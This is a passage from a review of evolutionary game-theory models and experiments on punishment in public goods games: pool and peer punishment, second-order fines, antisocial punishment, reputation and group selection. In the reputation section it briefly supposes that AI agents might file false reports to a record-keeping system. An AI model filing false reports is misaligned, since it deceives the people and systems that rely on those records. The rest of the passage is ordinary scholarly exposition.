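| Both | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 14% is 1/7, rounded. Without second-order fines, abstainers replace free-riders, and then either contributors or pool-punishers replace abstainers, with equal probability. Contributors replace pool-punishers, and free-riders replace contributors. Pool-punishers take over in only half of the cycles, so they hold the population 1/7 of the time, and the three other strategies hold it 2/7 of the time each. With second-order fines, the cycle stops the first time pool-punishers replace abstainers.

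In the long run, peer punishers make up an average of (*M* + 2)/(*M* + 8) of the population, where *M* is the population size. As in the model by Hauert and colleagues, they do better in larger populations, where chance takeovers are rarer. Second-order fines don't change their share, because when exploration is rare, the population never contains more than two strategies at once. A peer punisher therefore never shares a group with both a free-rider and a contributor who doesn't punish free-riders.

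When peer and pool punishment are both available, second-order fines decide which one wins, because pool-punishers fine peer punishers for not paying into the fund. Sigmund and colleagues assumed that peer punishers don't retaliate, but this matters little. In a population of only these two types, everyone contributes to the joint effort, so peer punishers have no offence to punish.

The fund still can't get started unless members can abstain. In a compulsory game, free-riders take over in the long run. Population size also matters. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) analyses an infinitely large population, where contributors, free-riders and abstainers rise and fall in cycles without any of them taking over completely. A rare pool-punisher in this mixture earns less than average over each cycle, so pool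 punishment cannot spread, even though second-order fines would protect it once it was common.

One proposed solution is a second fund that rewards contributors and gives a bonus to those who also pay for punishment, called pool-punishers. Agents that pay into the reward fund can spread even when they start out rare, and the bonus then lets pool-punishers spread and replace them. By the end nobody pays into the reward fund, and second-order fines, which are fines on agents that don't pay for punishment, are enough to keep the pool-punishers in place.

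### The price of stability

When nobody offends, each member of a population of peer punishers nets 2, while each pool-punisher nets 1.3. Pool-punishers earn 35% less because they contribute to the fund every round.

Second-order fines lower the population's average payoff by more than the breakdowns they prevent. When both kinds of punishment are available without these fines, the population spends about 97% of the long run in states where everyone contributes. Each agent nets 2 in these states, except during the small share of time spent in pool punishment. Averaged over all states, including free-riding and abstention, the payoff is about 1.95 per agent. With second-order fines, it settles permanently at 1.3. Selection favors the lower-payoff arrangement because no individual newcomer can do better by leaving it, whatever the group's average payoff.

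The fund compares better with peer punishment when agents explore more. In simulations with an imitation strength of 10, Sigmund and colleagues found that an exploration rate of around one in a hundred was enough to destroy cooperation among peer punishers, although cooperation in the earlier model by Hauert and colleagues had survived about that rate. Abstainers, who earn only 1, then dominated. Pool punishment with second-order fines survived much higher exploration rates, so its payoff of 1.3 was then higher.

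The fee also can't rise much further. Pool-punishers must earn more than abstainers, so with these payoffs the fee has to stay below 1. If a fund raised its fee to pay for costlier monitoring or for pursuing second-order free-riders, its members could switch to abstaining even if its fines worked perfectly.

### Can the fund pay its bills?

Sigmund and colleagues assumed that each payment produces a fixed fine per offender, however many offenders there are. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, instead kept accounts. His agents sit on a grid, play in overlapping groups of five with their neighbours, and copy those neighbours. Nobody can abstain. Each punisher pays 1 into a central fund, which has to spend as much on every fine as the offender loses. If *P*, *C* and *F* are the shares of punishers, second-order free-riders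 and free-riders, the balance is

$$P-\gamma(\delta C+F),$$

where γ is the fine for free-riding and δ is the fraction of it that second-order free-riders pay.

The outcome changed abruptly when the second-order fine passed the punishers' fee. With δ at one half and a multiplier of 4, second-order free-riders paid 0.995 when the full fine was 1.99. This was slightly less than the fee, and they replaced the punishers completely. At a full fine of 2.01 they paid 1.005, and the punishers eliminated them. The fund could stay solvent only in the second case, and in some conditions it could do so with ordinary free-riders making up as much as half of the population. This limit arises because, with a fine of 1 and no second-order free-riders, each punisher's fee covers one free-rider's fine.

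Perc concludes that second-order free-riders threaten an institution more than free-riders do. His model makes this conclusion somewhat easy to reach, because the fund imposes its fines everywhere even when it has run out of money. A punisher and a second-order free-rider therefore differ only in whether they pay the fee or the fine, and whichever pays more always loses. A fund that could fine only as many offenders as it could afford would be weakest when it had few members, which is when deterrence matters most.

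A fund can also spend too much on enforcing its own fees. In *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020), agents play a compulsory game in groups of nine, and the fund divides its budget between fining free-riders and fining contributors who haven't paid its fees. Punishers died out when the fund spent too little on fining those contributors, but also when it spent almost everything on it. The simulations started with all strategies equally common, so they show when such a fund can win if punishers are already common, but not how punishers become common.

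### Paying to keep a good name

Members may also contribute to enforcement because others are watching. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis et al., 2024) models two nested social dilemmas. In the inner one, cooperating demands too much, or is too hard to observe, for reputation alone to sustain it. In the outer one, individuals contribute to an institution that improves the incentives in the inner one. If contributing demands little enough and is visible enough, concern for reputation can sustain it, and the institution then provides the stronger incentive that reputation couldn't.

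For example, suppose a good name is worth 0.8 to each agent in the game by Sigmund and colleagues. To keep it, an agent would pay 0.7 into the fund but wouldn't give up 1 for the common pot. Once the other four members have paid into the fund, an agent that withholds its contribution to the pot is fined 2.8. Concern for reputation has then produced a fine three and a half times the value of a good name, without any fines for failing to pay into the fund.

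Reputation can work this way only if agents recognise one another across games and treat those who pay for enforcement better than those who don't. If an agent can escape a bad record by taking a new name, its reputation may be worth less than 0.7. Whoever keeps track of reputations also takes on some of the burden of enforcement, though avoiding a bad partner will often cost less than fining one.

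### Tests with people

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski tested the role of second-order fines with their "police" fund. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that some groups could use only peer punishment, some only the fund, and some both. In every group, only free-riders faced fines at first, and second-order free-riders faced them too in later rounds. The switch had very little effect in the peer groups, which played ten rounds before it and fifteen after. Where the fund was available, the switch greatly increased the number of people who paid for it. Both results agree with the model.

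Zhang and colleagues then tested the competition between peer punishment and a punishment fund more closely. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, who played 50 rounds anonymously. In each round, a player received 3 units, worth 10 cents each, and chose to join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a fund, or to stay out and receive an extra 0.5 units. Contributing to a game took 1 unit, which was tripled and went to the other players in that game. Peer punishers paid 0.5 units per offender, while members of the fund paid 0.5 in advance. Either way, each offender lost 1 unit per punisher. In nine groups the fund fined only free-riders, and in the other nine it fined everyone who hadn't paid into the fund.

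After every round, players saw how each strategy had done and had 15 seconds to choose again, which encouraged them to copy what was working. About 71% of switches were to a strategy that had just earned more, so their behavior came close to the payoff-biased imitation that the model assumes.

| | Fund fines free-riders only | Fund fines everyone who hasn't paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
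| Chose the fund, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Contributed, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Players started with similar preferences in both treatments but learned to make different choices. Those who joined the fund paid for punishment in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when it didn't fine second-order free-riders (players who didn't pay for punishment), and in 3,155 of 3,174 when it did. This strongly supports the central prediction that people who copy success will maintain a punishment fund only if it also punishes those who don't pay into it.

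Peer punishment did worse than the model predicts in one treatment and better in the other. Without second-order fines, the model predicts a long-run share of about 95% for peer punishers, but only 12% of decisions in the peer game were to punish. The share of players contributing in that treatment fell from about three quarters in the first round to roughly half that level later. With second-order fines, the model predicts that the fund will take over completely, but a third of players were still choosing the peer game at the end. Zhang and colleagues describe peer punishment as eroding gradually instead of being displaced.

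Fifty rounds may have been too few. The design also protected peer punishment. Nobody could retaliate against a punisher, whereas retaliation has led to costly feuds in other experiments. Players who preferred peer punishment also had a separate game, where pool-punishers could not fine them for not paying into the fund. In the model, the two types share groups, and pool-punishers can fine them.

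In the treatment with second-order fines, only 9% of decisions in the peer game were to punish, but that was enough to keep free-riding down to 16%. Those who punished averaged 3.78 units a round, while contributors who left punishment to them averaged 4.77. Members who paid into the fund averaged 4.49. The peer game depended on a small minority who earned less because they supported it, so it might well have collapsed if play had continued.

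The payoff gap between the peer game and the more stable fund was also smaller in practice. With full contributions, the average payoff would have been 5 units a round in the peer game and 4.5 with the fund. The actual averages were 4.49 and 4.46, so free-riding and fines had removed nearly all of the peer game's advantage.

In both experiments, the experimenters rather than the players wrote the rule that made the fund work. Sasaki and colleagues (2014) see a puzzle in how such a rule could arise. Members can punish non-payment only if they already regard it as an offence, and they have no reason to before the fund exists. People also rarely punish second-order free-riders themselves, so it is unclear why they would want an authority that does.

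In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) had people choose between a community that fined those who didn't pay for enforcement and one that did not fine them. Players tended towards the lenient community when they could move between the two at any time, but chose the strict one when they had to vote once on a rule that would bind everyone. Zhang and colleagues didn't offer this choice, because each of their groups had either a strict fund or a lenient one. Letting each agent copy whatever currently earns more is much more like moving between communities than holding a binding vote, so it may favour the lenient rule even where the strict one would last longer.

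## When does selection favour punishing those who contribute?

In most of the models so far, only contributors can punish, and nobody can fine an agent for contributing. Modellers usually left out such fines, known as antisocial punishment, because they looked pointless. A free-rider that fines a contributor gives up payoff and discourages the contributions it benefits from.

Leaving out the option to punish contributors gives them an advantage. In the optional game by Hauert and colleagues, contributors replace abstainers, free-riders replace contributors, and abstainers replace free-riders. The modellers gave only contributors a variant that can fine whoever is about to replace them, which is partly why the cycle tends to stop at contributors who punish.

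### Letting every strategy punish

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, let every agent punish. Each agent contributes, free-rides or abstains, and decides separately for each of these three groups whether to fine its members. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Abstainers don't play the game, but they can still impose and receive fines afterwards.

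Selection works through a Moran process, in which agents copy one another with probability proportional to *e*<sup>π</sup>, where π is the payoff of the agent copied. Rand and Nowak calculated long-run shares for 100 agents in groups of five when exploration is very rare. They used 100,000 random combinations of the multiplier, the safe income, the fine and the punisher's own loss.

| Average long-run share | No punishment | Contributors may fine free-riders | Anyone may fine anyone |
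|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Free-riders | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Abstainers | 48% | 8% | 37% |
| Agents that fine free-riders | – | 78% | 41% |
| Agents that fine contributors | – | – | 40% |
| Agents that fine abstainers | – | – | 37% |

Punishment raised contributors' long-run share from 34% to 87%, but the whole gain disappeared once the other strategies could punish too. Contributors' share was then below half in over 98% of the combinations.

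In the exceptions, where contributors' share exceeded 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all combinations, and the pot was usually very productive. Heavy fines protect every strategy from being displaced, including those that contribute nothing. When fines are too weak to do this, a productive pot can allow contributors to succeed. In compulsory games, however, selection never favoured contributing, even with weak fines and a productive pot, and free-riders that fine contributors were always the most common type.

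### Why abstainers fine contributors

Abstainers account for about four fifths of the agents that fine contributors, even though they have no stake in the pot. They gain because fines can stop contributors from spreading. Contributors normally spread among abstainers because any two who meet earn more than an abstainer does. With the payoffs used earlier, a lone contributor among abstainers that fine it has no partner, so it gets the safe income of 1, loses 4 in fines and ends with −3. The four abstainers in its group end with 0.7 each, and abstainers in other groups still have 1. Contributors would need to make up about 58% of a large population before they earned more than abstainers that fine them.

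Free-riders can protect themselves from abstainers in the same way. If four free-riders in a group each fine an abstainer, the abstainer ends with a payoff of −3 and each free-rider with −0.3.

Fining contributors benefits the strategy, but an individual abstainer does better by leaving the fining to its neighbours, because it then keeps 1 instead of 0.7. Antisocial punishers therefore have a second-order free-rider problem too. This problem hardly matters when exploration is very rare, because the population then never contains more than two strategies at once. When there are no contributors, abstainers that would fine them lose nothing by it, so they can become common by drift. Contributors soon replace abstainers that don't punish them, but abstainers that do punish them remain until drift removes them. Peer punishers maintained a population of contributors in the same way in the model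 by Hauert and colleagues.

More exploration doesn't help contributors either. The earlier finding that frequent exploration can sustain punishers even in a compulsory game assumed that exploration never produces antisocial punishers. Hauser, Nowak and Rand dropped that assumption in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*. If agents pick among all strategies almost at random, half of them punish contributors and half punish free-riders. Each member of a group of five then expects to lose 2 in fines whatever it does, and a contributor still earns 0.42 less than a free-rider, the same gap as in the game without punishment. Their simulations agreed with this over a wide range of exploration rates.

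### Do people who opt out punish contributors?

Rand and Nowak used the model to predict that many people who give little in a compulsory game would rather not play, and that these people punish high contributors. They tested both predictions online with groups of four, in a game that doubled contributions.

In the first experiment, 73 people could play with 40 cents or stay out and receive 50 cents, and 32% stayed out. Everybody then had to play a second game with new partners. Those who had stayed out gave about 20 cents on average, and those who had played gave about 31 cents.

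In the second experiment, 196 people made the same choice and then played a compulsory game with punishment. Players could pay 4 cents to take 12 from someone, or 8 cents to take 24, and had to state in advance which fine, if any, they would impose for each possible contribution. On a scale from 0 (no fine) to 2 (the 24-cent fine), the average fine for people who contributed at least as much as the punisher was 0.59 among players who had opted out and 0.30 among the others.

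This fits the model only loosely. The model's abstainers punish from outside the game, whereas these people punished inside a game they had wanted to avoid. Rand and Nowak allow for other explanations.

Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, repeated the test in person with 236 people from two Italian regions, but let those who stayed out punish from outside. When the people who had opted out had to play, they again gave less than the others, about 24 of 40 tokens compared with 28. But they spent very little on fining high contributors, and low contributors did most of that fining. Only 38 people opted out of the game with punishment, and staying out paid them 40 tokens, no more than a player could keep by giving nothing. Rand and Nowak's offer of 50 cents may have attracted a different kind of person. Still, the Italian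 design is closer to the model, and its result is evidence against abstainers being the main source of antisocial punishment in humans.

### Keeping outsiders out

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied that Rand and Nowak's result depends on abstainers being able to punish. If abstainers can neither impose nor receive fines, contributors can invade a population of abstainers, and abstainers can invade a population of free-riders. Free-riders may still fine contributors, but a lone free-rider that does so among four punishing contributors ends with a payoff of −2.8. Only a population of contributors that fine free-riders can still resist invasion, so cooperation survives.

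This remedy works only in a closed group, and Hauser and colleagues found that it fails when exploration is frequent. When the nine remaining strategies are equally common, contributors and free-riders each lose about 1.8 in fines on average, while abstainers lose nothing, so punishment mostly gives agents a reason to abstain. A platform could close the group by letting only the agents working on a job fine one another, but the remedy would still fail if the training process explored heavily.

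### Keeping the same neighbours

Antisocial punishers also have second-order free-riders, who can end up protecting contributors. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) uses the same kind of grid as Perc's model of a punishment fund, where agents play with their neighbours and copy them. Each agent is an ordinary contributor, an ordinary free-rider, a contributor that fines free-riders, or a free-rider that fines contributors.

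With a multiplier of 3.8, contributors can survive by clustering alone, and antisocial punishers last only in a tiny range of conditions. With a multiplier of 3, clustering is no longer enough to save contributors. If the grid then holds only the two punishing strategies, the antisocial punishers win at every fine. Adding ordinary free-riders reverses this result in a sizeable range of conditions.

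One of their runs, on a grid of 640,000 agents, shows how. Both kinds of contributor almost disappeared at first, but a small cluster of punishing contributors survived inside a patch of ordinary free-riders and then grew until it filled the grid. Antisocial punishers would have beaten the cluster if they had reached it, but a thin layer of ordinary free-riders around it kept them away. This layer formed because an ordinary free-rider earns more than an antisocial punisher at the cluster's edge, where there are contributors to fine and fining lowers the punisher's own payoff. The punishing contributors could expand into the layer.

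Contributors who punish can take hold only if agents have a limited set of lasting neighbours. In a well-mixed population with these four strategies, contributors die out whenever the multiplier is below the group size. Punishing must also reduce the punisher's own payoff enough to hold antisocial punishers back, but not so much that contributors who punish fail too. The population must also be large, because in a small one the last cluster of contributors who punish could easily vanish before it started to grow.

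### Making punishers known

Reputation can direct punishment at free-riders more simply. *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) models pairs in which a donor can give up 1 to give a recipient 4. The recipient can then give up 1 to fine the donor 3, and it may fine donors who refuse, donors who help, both or neither. With probability λ, the donor knows in advance how this recipient punishes. Some donors are opportunists. When they know how the recipient punishes, they help only if it fines donors who refuse and doesn't fine donors who help. When they don't know, some help and others refuse.

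Consider a recipient that fines refusals, facing an opportunist of the kind that refuses when in doubt. With probability λ the donor knows about the fine and helps, which brings the recipient 4. Otherwise the donor refuses and the recipient loses 1 by fining it. Punishing pays if 4λ > 1 − λ, so λ must exceed 20%. More generally, in a large population the condition is

$$\lambda > \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+b},$$

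where γ is the punisher's loss and *b* is the benefit of being helped. Neither the size of the fine nor the donor's own sacrifice matters much. A recipient that fines helpful donors gains nothing from being known, because opportunists then keep their help for others.

Hilbe and Traulsen simulated 80 agents. When λ was 0, hardly anyone helped, and antisocial punishment drifted to substantial levels because there were almost no helpers to fine. When λ was above the threshold, recipients almost immediately began fining only refusals, even if no agent did so at the start.

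Reputation works as a remedy only if agents can see records before they act and if they respond to those records. The records must also be true, but AI agents might file false reports. The threshold rises with group size, so reputation is a better remedy for small groups than for large ones.

### Making the fund visible

Sanctioning institutions can also be antisocial, when members pay into a fund that fines contributors. García and Traulsen (2019) allowed for this in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, which uses a version of the pool-punishment game by Sigmund and colleagues. Agents can support a fund against free-riders, a fund against contributors, both or neither. One supporter is enough to establish a fund, and each supporter gives up 0.7 and adds 1.5 to the fine.

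When agents can't see which funds exist, adding antisocial funds lowers the share of contributors by about 6 percentage points. The antisocial funds never become common, but they help other non-contributing strategies take over.

When agents can see the funds before deciding whether to contribute, there are 65 possible strategies, and the population spends most of its time as a mixture of supporters and opportunists. Supporters back the fund against free-riders. Opportunists support no fund and contribute only if this fund is in place. A supporter always nets 1.3. An opportunist nets 2 if at least one of its four partners is a supporter, and 0 otherwise. If opportunists make up a share *x*, the two types earn the same when 2(1 − *x*<sup>4</sup>) = 1.3, which gives *x* = 77%. The remaining 23% are supporters, and 73% of groups contain at least one. An agent that supported an antisocial fund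 in this population would earn at most 0.8, so its strategy couldn't spread.

The opportunists are second-order free-riders, but they don't have to be fined, because a group without a supporter has no contributions for them to share. The game doesn't have to be optional either. However, agents must be able to see the fund and base their behaviour on it, and about a quarter of the groups still end up with no fund and no contributions.

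### Antisocial punishment across societies

The human evidence comes mainly from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which reports a public goods experiment repeated with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. Participants played with and without punishment. In the rounds with punishment, they learned how much others had fined them but not who had done it. The paper defines a fine as antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

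In some places people fined only low contributors, and in others they fined high contributors just as much. Where this antisocial punishment was strong enough, it wiped out the increase in contributions that punishment brought elsewhere. It was stronger in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

Rand and Nowak reanalysed the first round of punishment. They estimated that in Nottingham, the odds that a player would fine someone who had given less than the player had were about 160 times the odds for someone who had given as much or more. The ratio was 56 in Boston, 9 in Zurich and 5 in Athens. In Minsk and Muscat it was slightly below 1, and in 5 of the 16 places the difference was not statistically significant.

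Similarly, conditions with fewer contributors produce more antisocial punishment in their model. But the experiment is not strong enough to confirm the model, because countries differ in many ways besides how common contributors are, and a correlation across 16 places can't show whether weak institutions encourage antisocial punishment or the reverse.

In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz, Gächter and colleagues (2023) describe one-shot games in which antisocial punishment appeared in Russia but was negligible in Switzerland. They expected a similar contrast in their own one-shot games with 360 students, with more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain, but the differences were small. Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less, mainly because they expected less from others.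 Turkish players had punished high contributors substantially in the repeated game by Herrmann and colleagues, so at least some of the variation between societies may depend on playing repeatedly.

The effect of punishment also depends on the task. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) worked in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, and found that it undermined contributions in the standard game. When they made the group's result depend on the lowest contribution, people punished less and sanctions raised contributions substantially. A free-rider in that game can't benefit from others' higher contributions, because its own low contribution limits the whole group's result.

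### Counter-punishment

Free-riders may also retaliate against whoever fined them. In the five-agent game with one free-rider, three contributors and one punisher, the free-rider ends with 1.4 and the punisher with 1.1. If the free-rider then spends 0.3 to fine the punisher in return, the free-rider drops to 1.1 and the punisher to 0.1. The punisher now trails the other contributors by 1.3 instead of 0.3, so selection against punishing becomes much stronger.

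In a 2008 experiment with people, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to the public goods game in which players could fine those who had just fined them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, punishing free-riders prevailed despite retaliation when agents knew enough about one another, because punishers gained more from their reputation than they lost to retaliation. If retaliation is certain, so that a punisher loses 3 for every fine of 3, the condition above requires donors to know a recipient's record at least 43% of the time instead of 20%. Nikiforakis's players had much less opportunity to earn such a reputation with new partners.

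### Revenge, rivalry or dislike

Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment in repeated games. Even when players don't know who fined them, a low contributor can guess that it was a high contributor. But revenge can't be the whole explanation, because antisocial punishment was already common in the first round of Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, before anyone had been fined, and it also appeared in the one-shot games in Russia.

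Rivalry is the explanation closest to payoff-driven selection. Raihani (2021) discusses the idea that punishment began as spite, which harms both sides but leaves the punisher relatively better off. Spite has this effect only in small populations, because fining one rival lowers the average payoff of the other *N* − 1 agents by the fine divided by *N* − 1. With a fine of 1 and a loss of 0.3 to the punisher, the punisher gains relative to that average only in a population of four or fewer. Hilbe and Traulsen also found that spite needs a small population, as well as a high degree of anonymity and punishment that takes little from the punisher. They point out that many laboratory experiments have all these features and may exaggerate how spiteful people are. A training set-up that ranks a handful of anonymous agents against one another would have them too.

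Rivalry also doesn't explain whom low contributors punish. High contributors earn the least within a group, so a player who wanted to overtake the leaders would fine free-riders. Yet the low contributors studied by Pancotto and colleagues spent more on punishment the further a target's contribution rose above 20 of 40 tokens. They did so in their first game with punishment, when they had no earlier punishment to avenge. This fits better with a dislike of people who give more than oneself, which may arise because generous players make others look bad or raise what the group expects. Payoff-driven selection wouldn't by itself produce this human motive in AI agents, although agents trained on human behaviour might pick it up.

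## Does competition between groups favour groups that punish?

In the basic game, a punisher never earns more than a contributor in the same group who doesn't punish. But a group with punishers can be more productive than a group of free-riders. If productive groups grow, conquer their neighbours, attract members or get copied by outsiders, the group's success may make up for the punishers' disadvantage within it. Biologists call this group selection, or cultural group selection when behaviour spreads by learning instead of birth. It rarely sustains contribution without punishment, because free-riders usually take over a group long before that group loses to another.

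### A disadvantage that shrinks

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson argued that group selection can sustain punishing more easily than contributing. In their model, contributing leaves an individual with 0.2 less than a free-rider in the same group, however many free-riders there are. A punisher also contributes, and loses a further 0.2 times the group's share of free-riders. If half the group free-rides, the punisher earns 0.1 less than a non-punishing contributor. If the only free-riding comes from contributors' mistakes, which happen 2% of the time, the gap is 0.004, a fiftieth of the gap between a contributor and a free-rider.

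The size of the advantage matters because competition between groups is slow. The modellers chose parameters so that a trait with an advantage of 0.2 spreads through a group in about 50 rounds, while a group lasts about 133 rounds on average before another replaces it. Free-riders have this advantage over contributors, so they take over most groups of contributors too quickly for group selection to help. Non-punishers, with an advantage of only 0.004, would need roughly 2,500 rounds to displace punishers, and a group can fight dozens of conflicts in that time.

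The simulation had 128 groups and ran for 2,000 rounds. One group started with only punishers and the other 127 with only free-riders. After each round, every agent met another agent, which came from its own group 99% of the time. The more the other agent had earned, the more likely the first was to copy it. Groups then paired up at random, and 1.5% of the pairs fought. The group with fewer free-riders was more likely to win, and the winner replaced the loser's members with copies of its own. Punishing helped a group win fights only by keeping free-riders rare.

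With punishers, contributing stayed common in groups of several dozen, compared with roughly ten or fewer without them. More migration sharply reduced contributions, because mixing makes groups alike and so weakens the selection produced by conflict between them. At the standard setting, a free-rider loses 0.8 if everyone else in its group punishes it, so free-riding becomes a net loss once punishers exceed a quarter of the group. Cutting that maximum penalty to 0.2, which is no more than a free-rider saves by not contributing, reduced both punishing and contributing.

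The argument also depends on punishers losing almost nothing when offences are rare. If they must keep watch whether or not anyone offends, their disadvantage stops shrinking as offences become rarer, and group selection fails. A punishment fund has this problem because its members contribute every round, so it would have to rely on second-order fines instead of group selection.

The simulation also favours punishment by starting with one group made up entirely of punishers, which begins winning conflicts at once. It therefore explains how punishment spreads from group to group, but not how the first such group formed.

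### Are the groups families in disguise?

When few agents move and winners fill conquered territory with copies of themselves, an agent's neighbours mostly share its strategy. A punisher's sacrifice then benefits other punishers, much as help within a family benefits relatives. Laurent Lehmann, François Rousset and colleagues raised this objection in *Strong reciprocity or strong ferocity?* (2007), concluding that kinship, genetic or cultural, drives the evolution of such punishment. Powers and Lehmann (2013) also argue in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation* that if punishers act alone and bear the loss themselves, the behaviour can evolve only by benefiting relatives.

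Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether agents inherit contributing and punishing together. If every punisher also contributes, as Boyd and his co-authors assumed, punishers can spread when they are rare. If agents inherit the two behaviours separately, and these are reshuffled faster than selection acts, punishing can usually invade a population of free-riders only when it directly benefits the punisher. Axelrod's metanorm had a similar weakness.

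Defenders of group selection can accept most of this. Kin selection and group selection are often two ways of accounting for the same gains, and the later model of coordinated punishment explicitly included relatedness, at 0.07. The main disagreement is about whether groups differ enough, and for long enough, for selection between them to work. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, concede that genes move between human groups too quickly to maintain such differences, and base their case on culture.

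### Copying the majority

Immigrants erode the differences between groups, unless they adopt local behaviour when they arrive. Henrich and Boyd therefore combine payoff-biased imitation with a tendency to copy whatever most people do. If *p* is the share of people with some trait, it changes by

$$\Delta p=p(1-p)\,[(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\Delta b+\alpha(2p-1)],$$

where Δ*b* is the trait's payoff advantage, β rescales that advantage to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight on copying the majority. The last term is positive when more than half the group has the trait and negative when fewer do.

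Contributing could survive without punishment only if α exceeded one half, and a population that conformist could never adopt anything new, however useful. Much weaker conformity can sustain punishment, because when nearly everyone contributes, a punisher loses payoff only when somebody fails to. Boyd and his co-authors later used the same reasoning in their model. If contributors mistakenly fail to contribute at a rate *e*, and each fine takes ρ from its target and φ from the punisher, conformity keeps punishment common when α exceeds roughly *e*φ/ρ. With a 2% mistake rate, a fine of 1 and a loss of 0.3, this threshold is 0.6%.

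Adding second-order punishment as another stage reduces the threshold again, and third-order and later stages reduce it further. A stage comes into use only if somebody has slipped at every earlier one. With *i* stages in groups of *N*, the threshold is about

$$\alpha>\frac{e\varphi}{\rho}(Ne)^{i-1}.$$

With five people and the same numbers, a second stage reduces it to 0.06%. Once conformity maintains the last stage, ordinary payoffs maintain the earlier ones, because anyone who skips an earlier duty gets fined. This works only if mistakes are rarer than 1/*N*, or under 1% in a group of 100.

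When α is zero, payoffs are the only force on the population in the model. No number of stages is then enough, because copying success always erodes the last stage, however slowly.

Conformity also protects free-riding wherever free-riding is the custom, so Henrich and Boyd need a separate process to explain why contributing and punishing should become the more common custom. They propose that people compare payoffs across groups and tend to copy those who do better. With the contribution of 1 and the multiplier of 3 used earlier, and one stage of punishment, members of a contributing group average about 1.7 after mistakes and fines, while members of a free-riding group get 0. People who copy someone from another group will therefore tend to copy a contributor. Richer groups might also grow faster or field larger armies, but imitation can spread the custom without either.

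Henrich (2006) stresses the importance of this second step because sanctions can sustain harmful customs, such as binding girls' feet, as well as beneficial ones. Competition between groups favours the beneficial customs, provided that outsiders can see which groups are doing well and that the groups stay different while being compared.

### Groups that set their own budget

In Powers and Lehmann's simulation, groups decide how heavily to punish. There are 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Some people join a local institution and some abstain. A member's growth rate determines its expected number of children. Joining lowers this rate by 0.1, and contributing lowers it by another 0.1 and adds 0.9 to a common product. Each member inherits a preference about how to divide this product, and the group adopts the average. The group spends one part on sanctions,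 which fall equally on the free-riders, and the rest on technology such as irrigation, which lets the patch support more members.

Suppose a group of 18 contributors and 2 free-riders has a product of 16.2 and spends 15% of it, or 2.4, on sanctions. Each free-rider then loses 1.2 and saves only 0.1 by free-riding. If the group spent only 1%, each free-rider would lose 0.08, which is less than it saves.

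In a single well-mixed group, the institution doesn't last. Everyone lives under the same budget, so members who prefer a sensible budget have no more offspring than members who prefer a ruinous one. Preferences therefore drift until sanctions are too small and free-riders take over. Abstainers then replace the free-riders, because free-riders still bear the burden of running an institution that no longer produces anything.

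With 50 patches, groups spend different shares of their product on sanctions. Those that spend too much grow slowly, and those that spend too little fill with free-riders and shrink. Groups in between grow large and send out more migrants, who take their preferences with them. Spending on sanctions settled at around 10% to 20% of the product, and the number of members a patch could support rose about tenfold. When Powers and Lehmann let technology achieve more, groups grew from 20 people to about 1,000 and still kept free-riding rare.

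In this model, no group has to conquer another, but groups must start small. With more migration, they had to be smaller for contributors to get started. When patches mixed completely, contributors reliably got started only if a patch initially supported fewer than 17 people. Abstainers made it harder for the institution to spread because they gave people an alternative to it. By contrast, in the optional games of Hauert, Sigmund and their colleagues, abstainers allowed punishers to enter the population.

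Powers and Lehmann avoid much of the second-order problem by assuming that sanctions come out of the common product, so no individual punisher is at a disadvantage. In a version where some members contributed to the product but not to the sanctions, institutions still spread under a wide range of conditions. In another version, members could skip the work of setting up the institution, and it persisted even when only a small fraction did that work.

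### Moving to the group that punishes

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested in 2006 whether people would choose to live under sanctions. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) gives the full account and several follow-ups. The 84 participants played in populations of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 units and decided how many to put into their institution's pot, which grew by 60% and was split equally among its members. Each player then received another 20 units, and those in the sanctioning institution could spend some of these on rewarding or punishing one another. Each unit spent either gave another player 1 unit or took 3 away. All 12 then saw, anonymously, what everyone in both institutions had done and earned.

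With full contributions and no punishment a player earns 52, and with no contributions 40.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants choosing it, round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, round 1 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average payoff, round 1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
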